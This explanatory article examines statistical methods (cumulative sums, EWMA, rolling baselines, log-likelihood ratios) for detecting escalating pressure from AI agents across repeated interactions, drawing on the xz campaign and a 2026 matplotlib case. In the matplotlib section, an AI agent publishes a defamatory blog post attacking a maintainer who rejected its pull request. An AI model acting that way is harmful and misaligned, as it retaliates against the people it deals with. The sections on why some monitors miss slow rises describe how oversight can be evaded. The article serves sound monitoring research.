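# Detecting rising pressure across repeated interactions: cumulative sums, Bayesian change points, rolling baselines and hazard models

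## What does it mean to detect rising pressure across a history of interactions?

Change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with noticing when a stream of measurements starts to behave differently. It began in factory quality control, with the charts of Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page. Its uses now include detecting intruders in computer networks, failing machines and the onset of epidemics (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012).

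An AI agent that deals repeatedly with the same people also produces a stream of this kind. A coding agent may send one volunteer programmer dozens of messages over several months. If each message pushes slightly harder than the one before, a filter that checks messages one at a time may never stop one. A monitor can instead give each interaction a pressure score, a number for how strongly the agent pushes, blames, threatens or insults the other side, and then combine the scores over time. A rolling baseline compares the latest scores with a moving average of earlier ones. A cumulative sum adds up small excesses over the usual score until the total is too large to be explained by chance. Bayesian change-point detection continually updates the probability that the behaviour has already changed, and a hazard model estimates how likely open hostility is at the next interaction. No published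 study appears to have tested any of these methods on an AI agent's pressure on the same people over time, so the evidence for them comes from other kinds of data.

### The xz campaign, 2022

Slow pressure on a maintainer has worked at least once, though the published analyses point to a person or a small team rather than an AI. For years, an unpaid volunteer named Lasse Collin maintained xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems depend on, more or less alone. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Collin later gave Jia Tan the power to change the code, and in February 2024 the same account secretly added a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how Jia Tan gained that power, a good part of which involved nagging Collin.

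The nagging came from two other accounts, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, that posted to the project's public mailing list in the spring and early summer of 2022. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, reproduces eight of their messages with the date headers.

| Date (2022) | Account | Thread | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Kumar | Patch | Praises a patch by Jia Tan, then predicts that users will wait years for it |
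| 28 April | Kumar | Patch | Complains that patches sit on the list for years |
| 19 May | Ens | Java version | Asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version |
| 27 May | Kumar | Patch | Remarks that a month has gone by without a merge |
| 7 June | Kumar | Java version | Claims that Collin has lost interest and that progress needs a new maintainer |
| 14 June | Kumar | Java version | Accuses Collin of choking the project and asks why he delays a handover |
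| 21 June | Ens | Java version | Brings up Collin's mental health and urges him to give up one of the two versions |
| 22 June | Kumar | Patch | Asks for progress, and asks Jia Tan why Jia cannot commit the patch directly |

Cox dates Kumar's first complaint to 22 April, but the words Cox quotes from it appear under a 28 April header in Securelist's copy. The headers are safer to rely on, and the difference of a few days doesn't change the overall pattern.

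Collin's replies changed too. On 19 May he apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. On 8 June he pushed back, saying that he had not lost interest but had long-term mental health problems, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Thirteen days later Ens used Collin's illness to argue that he should step aside. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer and telling the list that a change in maintainership was under way. By the end of the year, Jia Tan was merging changes directly.

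A moderator probably wouldn't have removed any single message in the table. Mensching (2024), in *a microcosm of the interactions in open source projects*, reviewed the exchange after the backdoor came to light and found it typical: “This is exactly where these types of email threads go.” The pressure does not rise steadily. Kumar's last message is milder than the two before it, and the message from Ens on 21 June, perhaps the cruellest of the eight, opens with sympathy. Overall, though, the messages move from grumbling about a release schedule to telling a named man to hand over his project, and they arrive faster. Three weeks separate the second message from the third, while the last four fall within sixteen days.

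Nobody has proved that the accounts belonged together. Cox repeats journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, think it likely that the attacker created the extra personas to add credibility and pressure, while Securelist leaves open the possibility that Kumar and Ens were just two annoyed users. If one person wrote as both, a monitor has a single record of eight messages to examine. Otherwise, it has one record of six and another of two. Either way, the messages from Jia Tan, who stayed helpful and gained the most, are not included. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, place Kumar's complaints and Jia Tan's good work in the same opening stage of the attack, which they call building trust.

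### The matplotlib attack, February 2026

An attack can also come with hardly any run-up, as in a case involving matplotlib, a widely used plotting library for Python with around 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February 2026 the account crabby-rathbun opened a pull request, a proposal to change the project's code. The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through a computer and its own online accounts. The pull request proposed a minor speed-up in response to an issue labelled “Good first issue” (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The project's policy asks that any new code have a human behind it who understands the change.

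The agent replied with a link to a blog post that named Shambaugh in its title and accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". By Shambaugh's account, the agent had searched his past contributions and the wider web for material, and it presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh later charted the account's GitHub activity, which ran for 59 hours without a real break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The agent published the attack eight hours in. Since the pull request falls inside the same stretch, the escalation from pull request to attack took eight hours at most. The agent apologized before the stretch ended.

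How far the agent acted on its own is still disputed. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the affair a “social experiment”, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh reprints in a later instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, and described usually replying to the agent in five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered “you respond, dont ask me”. After complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post. Its personality file contained an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone.

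Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's unbroken activity and the speed of its research support the first explanation. However, nobody can verify an anonymous statement, the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and the only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub. Shambaugh was also the post's target, and the estimates are his alone, but he presents the evidence against his preferred explanation as fully as the evidence for it.

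Whichever explanation is true, a monitor would have had the same record: a pull request, a refusal, and then the attack. Adding up scores could not have given a warning, because no series of slightly raised scores came before the extreme one. Only a check on the single message before the agent published it could have helped, and that check would have had to cover the blog as well as GitHub, where the attack appeared only as a link. By contrast, accumulation can help with records like the xz messages, which are eight entries over eight weeks with none that stands out much.

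### History, baseline and change point

An interaction history is the time-ordered record of one agent's dealings with one person or one fixed group. Its unit is the interaction and not the day, so a detector that works on the history counts messages, reviews or calls however far apart they lie. (The quickening pace of the xz messages would therefore leave no trace in a history that held only pressure scores.)

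The baseline is the level and spread of scores to expect when nothing has changed. Some people are brusque from the first day, and some projects routinely use a tone that outsiders would find rude, so a raw score means little without a baseline. A baseline can be hard to establish. Kumar's first message was already a complaint, so there was no earlier calm period to compare against. A monitor would have had to use a baseline from the list's general traffic, from which Przymus and Durieux collected 307 messages for their study. If Mensching is right about how such threads usually go, that traffic would have been harsh enough for most of Kumar's complaints to fall within the normal range.

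A baseline allows all scores to be put on a common scale. The standardised score is the pressure score minus the baseline mean, divided by the baseline standard deviation. A value of 0 is a typical interaction, and a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the baseline mean. How to obtain the pressure scores, whether from human raters or from a language model, is a separate problem.

The change point is the interaction at which scores stop following the baseline. In the textbook setting that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, scores follow one known distribution before the change point and a different one from then on, as when a machine part breaks. A slow escalation fits this setting badly because the pressure at the change point is barely above its old level.

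### A sample history

A made-up series of 20 standardised scores illustrates these ideas and can also be used to compare the methods. The scores have a baseline mean of 0 and a baseline standard deviation of 1.

| Interactions | Standardised scores | Underlying mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2, 1.1, −0.6, 0.1, −0.4 | 0 |
| 9 to 14 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 1.2, 0.7 | rises from 0.15 to 0.90 |
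| 15 to 20 | 1.4, 0.9, 1.6, 1.3, 2.1, 1.7 | rises from 1.05 to 1.80 |

From interaction 9, the change point, the underlying mean rises by 0.15 per interaction, and the scores scatter around it. No score reaches 3, the usual limit for a single value, so a monitor that applied this limit to each interaction would have raised no alarm. The highest score is 2.1, at interaction 19. If scores follow a normal distribution, an agent that has not changed will produce a value at least that high about once in 56 interactions, and roughly three in ten unchanged histories of this length will contain one.

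The series is less noisy than real data would be. Its first eight scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with the value near 1 expected from the baseline, and the later scores stay within half a point of the rising mean. This makes it an easy test for any method, so it illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence of how often a method would succeed in practice.

### False alarms and delay

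A false alarm is one that comes before the change point, or in a history with no change. In the sample history, a rule that fired on any score above 1 would give a false alarm at interaction 5, before the agent's behavior changes. The detection delay is the number of interactions from the change point to the alarm, so an alarm at interaction 14 would have a delay of 5.

Detecting a rise quickly and avoiding false alarms are competing goals. A rule that raises an alarm at the very first interaction is never late, but it is nearly always wrong. False alarms can be eliminated by never raising an alarm, but then every real rise is missed. Every real detector falls between these extremes, so it makes no sense to praise one for its speed without checking how often it raises false alarms.

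The usual measure of how often false alarms occur is the average run length, which is the mean number of interactions before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Veeravalli and Banerjee call it the mean time to false alarm. With the limit of 3 on single scores, if the scores are independent and normally distributed, an unchanged agent has about a 0.00135 chance of exceeding the limit at any given interaction. The average run length is therefore 1/0.00135, or about 740 interactions. That is about fourteen years for an agent that writes to someone once a week, but 37 days for one that sends twenty messages a day. False alarms under this rule can come at any time, and about 13% of unchanged histories will have one within their first hundred interactions.

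Bayesian methods start with a prior, which gives the probability that the change begins at each interaction, and use it to calculate the probability that an alarm is false. Without a prior, that probability has no definite value, so Veeravalli and Banerjee use the mean time to false alarm when the change point is unknown and not random. In the same setting, they judge delay by the worst case, because no detector is the quickest for every possible change point. A trustworthy prior is hard to find for an agent that might start to pressure someone next week, next year or never.

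Their example with simulated data shows how long the delay can be. The mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th value, a shift too small to see in a plot. A good sequential method detects it only after about 500 more values, and Collin's eight messages would have ended long before that. The shift at the end of the sample history is eighteen times as large, and larger shifts show up sooner. But a method that needs hundreds of interactions is no use in a relationship that consists of twenty.

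### Deciding after every interaction

People worked out much of what they know about the xz campaign afterwards. Cox published his timeline on 1 April 2024, three days after the disclosure of the backdoor and nearly two years after Kumar's last message, so he had the whole sequence and knew how it ended. Statisticians call this kind of work offline analysis, which means examining a complete series to find whether it changed and, if so, where. It tends to locate a change more accurately than analysis done as scores arrive, because it can use the scores on both sides of the change. It suits an inquiry or an audit, but it would not have helped Collin in June 2022.

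An online detector runs while the history is still growing. After each interaction, it either raises an alarm or waits for another score, based only on the scores so far. (Mathematicians call the moment of alarm under this restriction a stopping time.) On 7 June 2022, when Kumar first called for a new maintainer, an online detector would have had five messages from two accounts. Waiting would have improved the evidence, but in the next three weeks Collin received three more messages and announced that a change in maintainership was in progress.

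The sample history shows the same difference. All twelve scores from interaction 9 onward are above zero. If an agent hasn't changed and its scores are equally likely to fall above or below zero, the probability of twelve in a row above zero is 1 in 4,096. An analyst with the full series would notice that run, even after making some allowance for having picked the starting point in hindsight. At interaction 12, however, the run is only four scores long, which has a probability of 1 in 16, and an agent that is doing nothing wrong will often produce such runs. At interaction 14, the probability is 1 in 64. An online detector has to set its alarm threshold somewhere along that run, without being given interaction 9 as the starting point.

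## How is one interaction scored, and when can scores be combined?

The messages in the sample history already had scores. In practice, someone has to turn each message into a number, and any method that adds up the numbers also adds up their errors. Over twenty messages, random errors partly cancel, but an error that always goes in the same direction grows twentyfold.

### What a pressure score should measure

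A pressure score should rise with the force an agent applies to a person, regardless of the topic or whether the agent is right. "This patch breaks the build" is blunt but puts little pressure on anyone. The score also needs several levels, because a yes-or-no label loses the small increases that make up a slow escalation.

Research on GitHub comes closest to a ready-made scale. *How heated is it?* (2022) examined locked discussion threads for "tone-bearing discussion features", which are parts of a sentence that convey a mood or style. It counted a feature as uncivil if the tone was unnecessarily disrespectful. *Incivility in Open Source Projects* (Ehsani, Imran and colleagues, 2024) applied nine uncivil categories to 404 threads from 213 projects. Maintainers had locked most of the threads as "too heated". Students labelled the comments, GPT-4 checked the labels, and two of the researchers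 settled the 549 disagreements. Of 5,961 comments, 1,365 received an uncivil label.

| Category | What the comment does | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter frustration | Expresses strong frustration or annoyance | 492 |
| Impatience | Complains that something is taking too long | 264 |
| Mocking | Makes fun of someone | 180 |
| Insulting | Makes derogatory remarks about someone | 174 |
| Vulgarity | Uses profanity | 71 |
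| Entitlement | Expects special treatment | 69 |
| Irony | Means the opposite of its words, in a mocking way | 64 |
| Identity attack or name-calling | Attacks race, religion, nationality, gender or sexual orientation | 28 |
| Threat | Warns of a bad consequence | 23 |

These categories describe tone, but a message can apply pressure without being hostile. "Sorry to bother you again, is there any news?" fits none of them, even the seventh time someone sends it. Neither does "I suppose we'll just have to manage without you", which uses guilt, or "a lot of people are waiting for this", which appeals to other users' needs. (All three examples are made up.) In the xz campaign, Ens's opening question about the Java version fits no category either. Kumar's prediction that users would wait years might count as impatience, but that label leaves out the appeal to other users.

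Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. *Toxicity Ahead* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025), which tries to forecast when GitHub threads will turn toxic, found that threads can start to go wrong without any of the nine categories, particularly through marked politeness such as "Would you mind". In the data from Ehsani and colleagues, 85 of the 404 threads contained no uncivil comment, yet maintainers had locked 78 of those as too heated. The maintainers or the student labellers may have misjudged some of the 78. The others presumably upset someone in a way that the categories do not cover.

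Relentless requests pose a further problem, because the seventh "any news?" is identical to the first. A scorer that receives the whole history could rate the seventh higher, but then the repetition would count twice, once in the score and again in the running total. Counting repeated requests as a separate measure is cleaner. Scoring guilt does require some context, though. A scorer could recognize that Ens was using Collin's mental health against him only if it had seen Collin's message about it. One compromise is to give the scorer the other person's recent replies but not the agent's own earlier messages.

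### Word lists, classifiers and language-model judges

A word list takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it can flag ordinary programming terms, such as "kill" for ending a process. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, warned that general-purpose toxicity detectors can misread "kill", "dump" and "junk". They tested four such detectors and one other tool on 6,533 code review comments and 4,140 chat messages, and performance fell more on the code reviews than on the chat. Consistently misreading "kill" does little harm if an agent always writes about processes, because its baseline already includes the error. But if the agent moves from documentation to process management, its scores will rise even though its tone has not changed.

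A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. ToxiCR, which was built for code review, learned from 19,651 comments, according to *ToxiSpanSE* (2023). Training on programmers' language does not remove the problem. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) ran a recent classifier called ToxiShield on 5,000 GitHub conversations, and it flagged far too many, often because of a single frustrated remark. Its F1 score for toxic conversations was 0.15. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of toxic cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Ministral, a small language model, scored 0.97 on the same conversations, but the comparison favours Ministral because a filter had already removed the conversations it was most likely to have mislabelled.

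Language models can take context into account, but they differ widely in how much they flag. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same instructions and 766 Reddit posts. Agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.45 to 0.72. Three human annotators scored 0.69 among themselves on a related measure, on the more heated half of the sample, so the best model came close to human consistency. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5-mini flagged about 29% of posts, the later GPT-5.4-mini 16% and GLM-4-32B 8%. Human annotators flagged 14.6%.

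On GitHub, the models tend to miss toxic conversations rather than flag harmless ones. Rahman and colleagues tested Nemotron-3-Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 898 labelled conversations. It classified all 696 non-toxic ones correctly but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. They then used Ministral to label 124,757 conversations and rechecked 1,874 doubtful cases by hand. Of the 169 labels they changed, 155 went from non-toxic to toxic. The missed cases came disproportionately from longer discussions, which is a problem for a monitor meant to catch pressure that builds up over many messages.

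Asking a model how confident it is reveals few of these errors. In the same study, the best cut-off on Ministral's stated confidence caught only 14% of its mistakes, and checking for disagreement with a second model caught 5%. A small classifier caught 69% using Ministral's 0-to-10 ratings of each conversation on eight qualities, such as escalation and subtle criticism. These ratings look more like a pressure score than a toxic/non-toxic label does, but the study used them only to find doubtful labels.

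### A rise in hostility, from people to machines

Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured how people's hostility toward AI systems changes over a conversation. They analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a public site where people compare chatbots. They used two detectors, a list of word patterns in eight categories and OpenAI's moderation classifier.

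The word patterns flagged 2.12% of users' turns and the classifier flagged 3.65%. Agreement between the word patterns and the classifier's harassment and hate flags alone was low (kappa = 0.12) because they detect different things. A command to ignore all previous instructions matches a word pattern but contains nothing toxic. A request for a racist joke is toxic but does not attack the assistant. Of the sampled turns flagged for harassment or hate but not by the word patterns, 8% were aimed at the assistant.

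The word patterns for insults, threats, profanity and identity-based hate matched more often as conversations went on. Among conversations with at least twelve user turns, the share of turns with a match rose from 0.53% at turn 2 to 1.25% at turn 12. Every figure comes from the same conversations (a fixed cohort). Without a fixed cohort, the hostile share can rise simply because calm conversations end earlier. Suppose 90 conversations with no hostile turns end by turn 5, while 10 others, in which one turn in ten is hostile throughout, run to turn 12. The hostile share would rise from 1% at turn 2 to 10% at turn 12, even though no user became more hostile.

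In the real data, the bias had the opposite effect and hid part of the rise. Across all conversations, the rise from turn 2 to turn 12 was 63%, which implies a starting value of about 0.77%. The cohort started lower and more than doubled, so the conversations that ended early were more hostile at turn 2.

It is less certain how much of the rise was real hostility. Profanity accounts for nearly nine in ten of this group's flags across the whole corpus, and a language-model judge found that only 11.5% of sampled profanity flags were real abuse of the assistant. The rest were cases such as fiction, role-play and pasted text. A human who rechecked 55 of the sampled flags put the share of real abuse at 16%. The 0.53% and 1.25% figures use raw flag counts, so the rise may only reflect users pasting in or writing more fiction with swearing as their sessions went on.

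### From a score to a log-likelihood ratio

A running total counts every point equally, wherever it falls on the scale. If a judge rates messages from 0 to 10, seven messages rated 1 add as much to the total as one message rated 7, which may not match how people experience them. The scale also has to be stable, so that a 4 means the same in June as it did in March.

Once the scale is stable, a monitor can standardise the scores. With a baseline mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 (made-up values), a score of 3.2 becomes (3.2 − 2.0)/0.8 = 1.5. If the baseline mean is estimated from 25 independent interactions, it will typically be off by a fifth of a standard deviation. Over the next 20 interactions, that error shifts the total of the standardised scores by 4 points, nearly as much as the 4.5 points by which a total of 20 independent scores typically varies by chance.

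The log-likelihood ratio turns a standardised score into evidence. It is the logarithm of how much more probable the score is after the change than before it. The probabilities of independent scores multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose that standardised scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean moves from 0 to δ at the change point. For a score z,

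log-likelihood ratio = ln[exp(−(z − δ)²/2) / exp(−z²/2)] = δz − δ²/2.

In the sample history, interaction 11 has a score of 0.9, so with δ = 1 its log-likelihood ratio is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The score is therefore about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as probable after a change as before. The next score, 0.2, gives −0.3, which counts against a change. The log-likelihood ratios for interactions 9 to 14 sum to 0.5, so even an analyst who knew to start at interaction 9 would have only weak evidence by interaction 14.

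The monitor needs a value for δ in advance. With δ = 1, only scores above 0.5 count as evidence of a change, and the underlying mean of the sample history does not pass 0.5 until interaction 12. So the first three interactions of the escalation count, on average, as evidence against a change. A smaller δ lowers the break-even point but also gives each score less weight.

The formula fails when most scores are zero. In the final labels from Rahman and colleagues, 0.76% of conversations are toxic. If single messages were toxic at the same rate and a monitor standardised the zeros and ones, each toxic message would score 11 standard deviations above the mean. Yet one message in 132 would be toxic on average even if nothing had changed.

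Such scores work better without standardisation. Instead, one can estimate how often each value occurs before and after a change, and take the logarithm of the after-to-before ratio. In an illustration using cohort figures from Zeng and colleagues, a flagged turn adds ln(1.25/0.53) = 0.86 to the total, and an unflagged turn adds ln(98.75/99.47) = −0.007. After the change, the total grows by only 0.0036 per turn on average. Reaching evidence of 20 to 1 would therefore take about 840 turns, so rare yes-or-no flags would be useless for detecting a rise of this size in a relationship of a few dozen messages.

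The same rule works for a bounded scale such as 0 to 5, where each of the six values gets its own log-likelihood ratio. Every value needs a nonzero estimated probability, because otherwise a single message could make the total infinite. If an agent that already scores 5 gets worse, its score stays at 5, and no conversion of the score can reveal the change.

### Correlated scores, uneven gaps and new scorers

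Log-likelihood ratios can be added only if the scores are independent, and hostile messages tend to cluster. Zeng and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other factors, the odds of a user's turn matching a word pattern were 26.6 times as high if the user's previous turn had matched one. When hostility was measured by the moderation classifier's harassment and hate flags instead, the odds were 44.6 times as high.

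Correlation between scores makes their running total vary more by chance. Suppose neighbouring standardised scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. The standard deviation of a total of 20 scores then rises from 4.5 to 7.5, and the chance that an unchanged agent reaches a total of 9 or more rises from about 2% to about 11%. A monitor could subtract half of the previous score from each new one, which removes the correlation in this example, but this would also shrink a lasting rise of one standard deviation to about 0.58 once the scores are standardised again. Alternatively, it could keep the scores and set the alarm threshold using real histories in which nothing changed.

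Uneven timing makes scores harder to combine. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub* (Imran, Zita and colleagues, 2025) found that in 202 toxic threads, 52% of first toxic comments came within an hour of the previous comment, while 9% came after more than a week. A total that ignores timing treats ten messages from one bad afternoon like ten spread over ten weeks, although the messages from one afternoon are probably much closer to a single piece of evidence. It also gives old evidence full weight after months of silence. A monitor can let the total decay over time. With a half-life of 30 days, a total of 4 falls to 1 after 60 days without contact. But decay also removes real evidence against an agent that escalates slowly. If messages come faster and faster, the shrinking gaps may be a sign of pressure and deserve a separate score.

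Replacing the scoring model can make scores rise when behaviour hasn't changed. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, moving from GPT-5.4-mini to GPT-5-mini would raise the share of flagged posts from 16% to 29% on the same posts. Measured against the old baseline, that is a shift of 0.35 standard deviations per post, or 7 points over 20 posts. Moving in the opposite direction could hide a real escalation. A change of scorer should affect most histories on the same date, which helps distinguish it from a change in one agent's behaviour. The safest course is to store the messages, rescore them with the new model and recalculate the baseline before the switch. The same steps apply to a new prompt.

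### Labelled data

Several collections could help to build or check a scorer.

| Source | Material | What has a label |
|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 5,961 comments in 404 GitHub threads | Each comment's tone; each thread's trigger, target and outcome |
| Imran and colleagues, *Understanding and Predicting Derailment* | 202 toxic and 696 non-toxic GitHub threads | Toxic comments and the points where threads began to go wrong |
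| Rahman and colleagues | 124,757 GitHub conversations | Each whole conversation |
| Sarker and colleagues | 10,673 code review comments and chat messages | Each message |
| Zhang and colleagues | 766 Reddit posts | Each post |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1.5 million user turns addressed to chatbots | Automatic flags on each turn, with a small checked sample |

None of these collections follows the same pair of parties across threads. The chatbot data contain no user identifiers, so nobody can link one person's conversations. GitHub usernames are public, so researchers could join threads into interaction histories. Rahman and colleagues identified 16 people who had each taken part in 10 to 24 toxic conversations, but did not trace how any of them treated a particular person over time. Their labels also apply to whole conversations, so the individual messages would still need scores.

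A detector tuned on artificial histories generated by a language model could learn a pace of escalation that real interactions do not follow. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared cyberbullying conversations written by three language models with conversations from teenagers' role-play. The models reproduced who attacked whom but distorted how the exchanges developed over time. GPT-4o tended to tone down the abuse, and Grok-2 tended to exaggerate it.

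## Why do averages and rolling baselines miss a slow rise?

The simplest rules for raising an alarm compare the latest standardised score, or an average of several, with a baseline. For a slow rise, the choice of baseline matters more than the averaging, because a baseline that moves with the scores hides most of the change.

### A limit on single scores

The rule behind Shewhart's control charts raises an alarm when the standardised score at interaction t, written z_t, passes a limit, usually 3:

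z_t > 3.

This rule uses only the current score. In the sample history, the score of 2.1 at interaction 19 follows ten scores above zero, but the rule would give the same result if it followed ten scores of zero.

The rule would do somewhat better with more realistic noise. If the scores scattered around the same rising mean with the full standard deviation of 1, about 36% of histories would contain a score above 3 between interactions 9 and 20, but the alarm would depend on a chance outlier. *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes* applied Shewhart's rules to the mood scores of people with bipolar disorder. The rules detected about a third of manic and depressive episodes in advance, and more than nine in ten alarms were false.

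### Averages with a fixed baseline

The plain average of all scores so far is

A_n = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)/n.

Noise partly cancels when independent scores are averaged, so the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and a limit of 3 for a single score becomes 3/√n for the average. At interaction 20 of the sample history, the average is 0.63, just below the limit of 0.67, so the rise goes undetected because the eight calm scores at the start lower the average. With a hundred calm scores instead of eight, the average would be 0.11 and the limit 0.28. An agent with a longer record of good behavior could therefore escalate for longer before the average revealed it.

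An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) reduces this problem by gradually discounting old scores:

E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}, with E_0 = 0.

With a weight λ of 0.2, the latest score counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16%, and the one before that for 12.8%. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the limit that the EWMA approaches after the first few scores. For standardised scores it is

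L√(λ/(2 − λ)),

where L is the number of standard deviations allowed. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the limit is 1.0. On the sample history the EWMA reaches 0.97 at interaction 18 and 1.19 at interaction 19, where it raises an alarm. The detection delay is 10.

Averaging also helps when a change is sudden and lasting. According to the run-length table from SAS, a limit of 3 on single scores takes about 44 scores on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation. An EWMA with a weight of 0.25 takes about 11, and it also goes longer between false alarms (503 scores compared with 370, when the chart watches for both rises and falls). Single scores are faster only for very large jumps. A shift of four standard deviations takes 1.2 scores to detect without averaging and 1.7 with it, which is a reason to keep a single-score limit alongside the EWMA.

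Psychologists use the same method to look for signs of returning depression. In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) set the weight λ to 0.10 and L to 2.40, which gives a limit of 0.55 and an expected 370 observations before a false alarm. On the sample history, these settings would raise an alarm at interaction 17, two earlier than the EWMA with a weight of 0.2, but would also produce more false alarms.

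### The rolling baseline

All the rules so far measure scores from a baseline that stays where it is. A rolling baseline is the mean of the previous w scores, and the monitor looks at the gap between it and the latest score:

G_t = z_t − (z_{t−1} + z_{t−2} + … + z_{t−w})/w.

Suppose that the expected score rises by b at every interaction. The previous score was then lower by b on average, the one before it by 2b, and the oldest in the window by wb. The expected gap is the mean of these differences:

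(b + 2b + … + wb)/w = b(w + 1)/2.

This formula does not include the number of interactions since the rise began, so the gap stops growing once the rising scores fill the window, however long the escalation lasts. With w = 8 and the sample history's rise of 0.15 per interaction, the expected gap levels off at 0.675 from interaction 16, and the actual gap never exceeds about 1.1.

For the expected gap to reach a limit of 3 with w = 8, the scores would have to rise by 0.67 standard deviations per interaction. At that pace, an agent would go from its usual tone to three standard deviations above it within five interactions. If the rise is any slower, the expected gap stays below the limit, though a chance outlier can still set off an alarm.

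A longer window allows a larger gap between the score and its rolling baseline, but the gap develops too late to be useful. If scores rise by 0.15 standard deviations per interaction, the expected gap can reach 3 standard deviations only with a window of at least 39 interactions. By the time rising scores fill that window, the expected score is nearly six standard deviations above its original level. It would have passed a fixed limit of 3 at about the twentieth interaction of the rise.

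An EWMA has the same weakness when the monitor uses it as a moving baseline. If the monitor subtracts the EWMA of earlier scores from the latest score, the expected gap levels off at b/λ, which is 0.75 in the sample history. The EWMA with a weight of 0.2 therefore misses the rise when used as the baseline, even though it detects the rise when the monitor compares it with a fixed baseline.

| What the monitor watches | Baseline | Limit | Highest value | Alarm |
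|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | Fixed at 0 | 3 | 2.1 | None |
| Plain average of all scores | Fixed at 0 | 0.67 at interaction 20 | 0.63 | None |
| EWMA, weight 0.2 | Fixed at 0 | 1.0 | 1.30 | Interaction 19 |
| Mean of last four scores | Fixed at 0 | 1.5 | 1.68 | Interaction 20 |
| Mean of last four scores | Mean of the eight before them | 1.84 | 0.95 | None |
| Latest score | Mean of previous eight | 3 | 1.1 | None |
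| Latest score | EWMA of earlier scores, weight 0.2 | 3 | 1.1 | None |

The two rows for the last four scores differ only in the baseline (each limit is three standard deviations of the quantity watched). The fixed baseline triggers an alarm, but with the moving baseline the highest value is barely half the limit. The rise is therefore missed because the baseline moves, not because the scores are averaged.

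The result also holds for histories less smooth than the sample. With full noise around the same rising mean, the rolling baseline would raise an alarm between interactions 9 and 20 in about 12% of histories, compared with 36% for the fixed limit on single scores. The EWMA with a fixed baseline would be above its limit at interaction 20 in about three-quarters of histories.

Some systems also recalculate the standard deviation as the window moves, which makes a slow rise even harder to detect. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods for spotting disease outbreaks. One of them, C1, subtracts the mean of the previous seven values from the current value, divides by their standard deviation, and raises an alarm at 3. If scores rise by exactly b each time, the current score is 4b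 above the mean and the standard deviation is 2.16b. The ratio is 1.85 for every value of b, so even a steep rise produces no alarm if it is steady. C1 is also prone to false alarms, because seven values give a poor estimate of the spread. With independent, normally distributed scores and no change, it would raise a false alarm about every 65 interactions.

### The "Peak + Accumulation" formula

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a paper on attacks against chatbots, attributes missed slow rises to averaging itself. It considers a filter that sits between an application and a language model and checks users' messages for prompt injection, which is text meant to override the model's instructions. The filter scores each message from 0 to 1 by matching it against suspicious phrases and blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7.

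Corll proves that a weighted average of equal scores always equals that score. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after four messages and still 0.5 after twenty, so the conversation never reaches 0.7. Corll's alternative is

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses, capped at 1.

The peak is the highest score of any single message, the match ratio is the share of messages with any match, and the categories are the different kinds of suspicious phrase found. Four messages at 0.5 in one category now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. A bonus of 0.2 applies when at least three scores in a row rise, and a bonus of 0.7 applies to a run of nearly identical messages.

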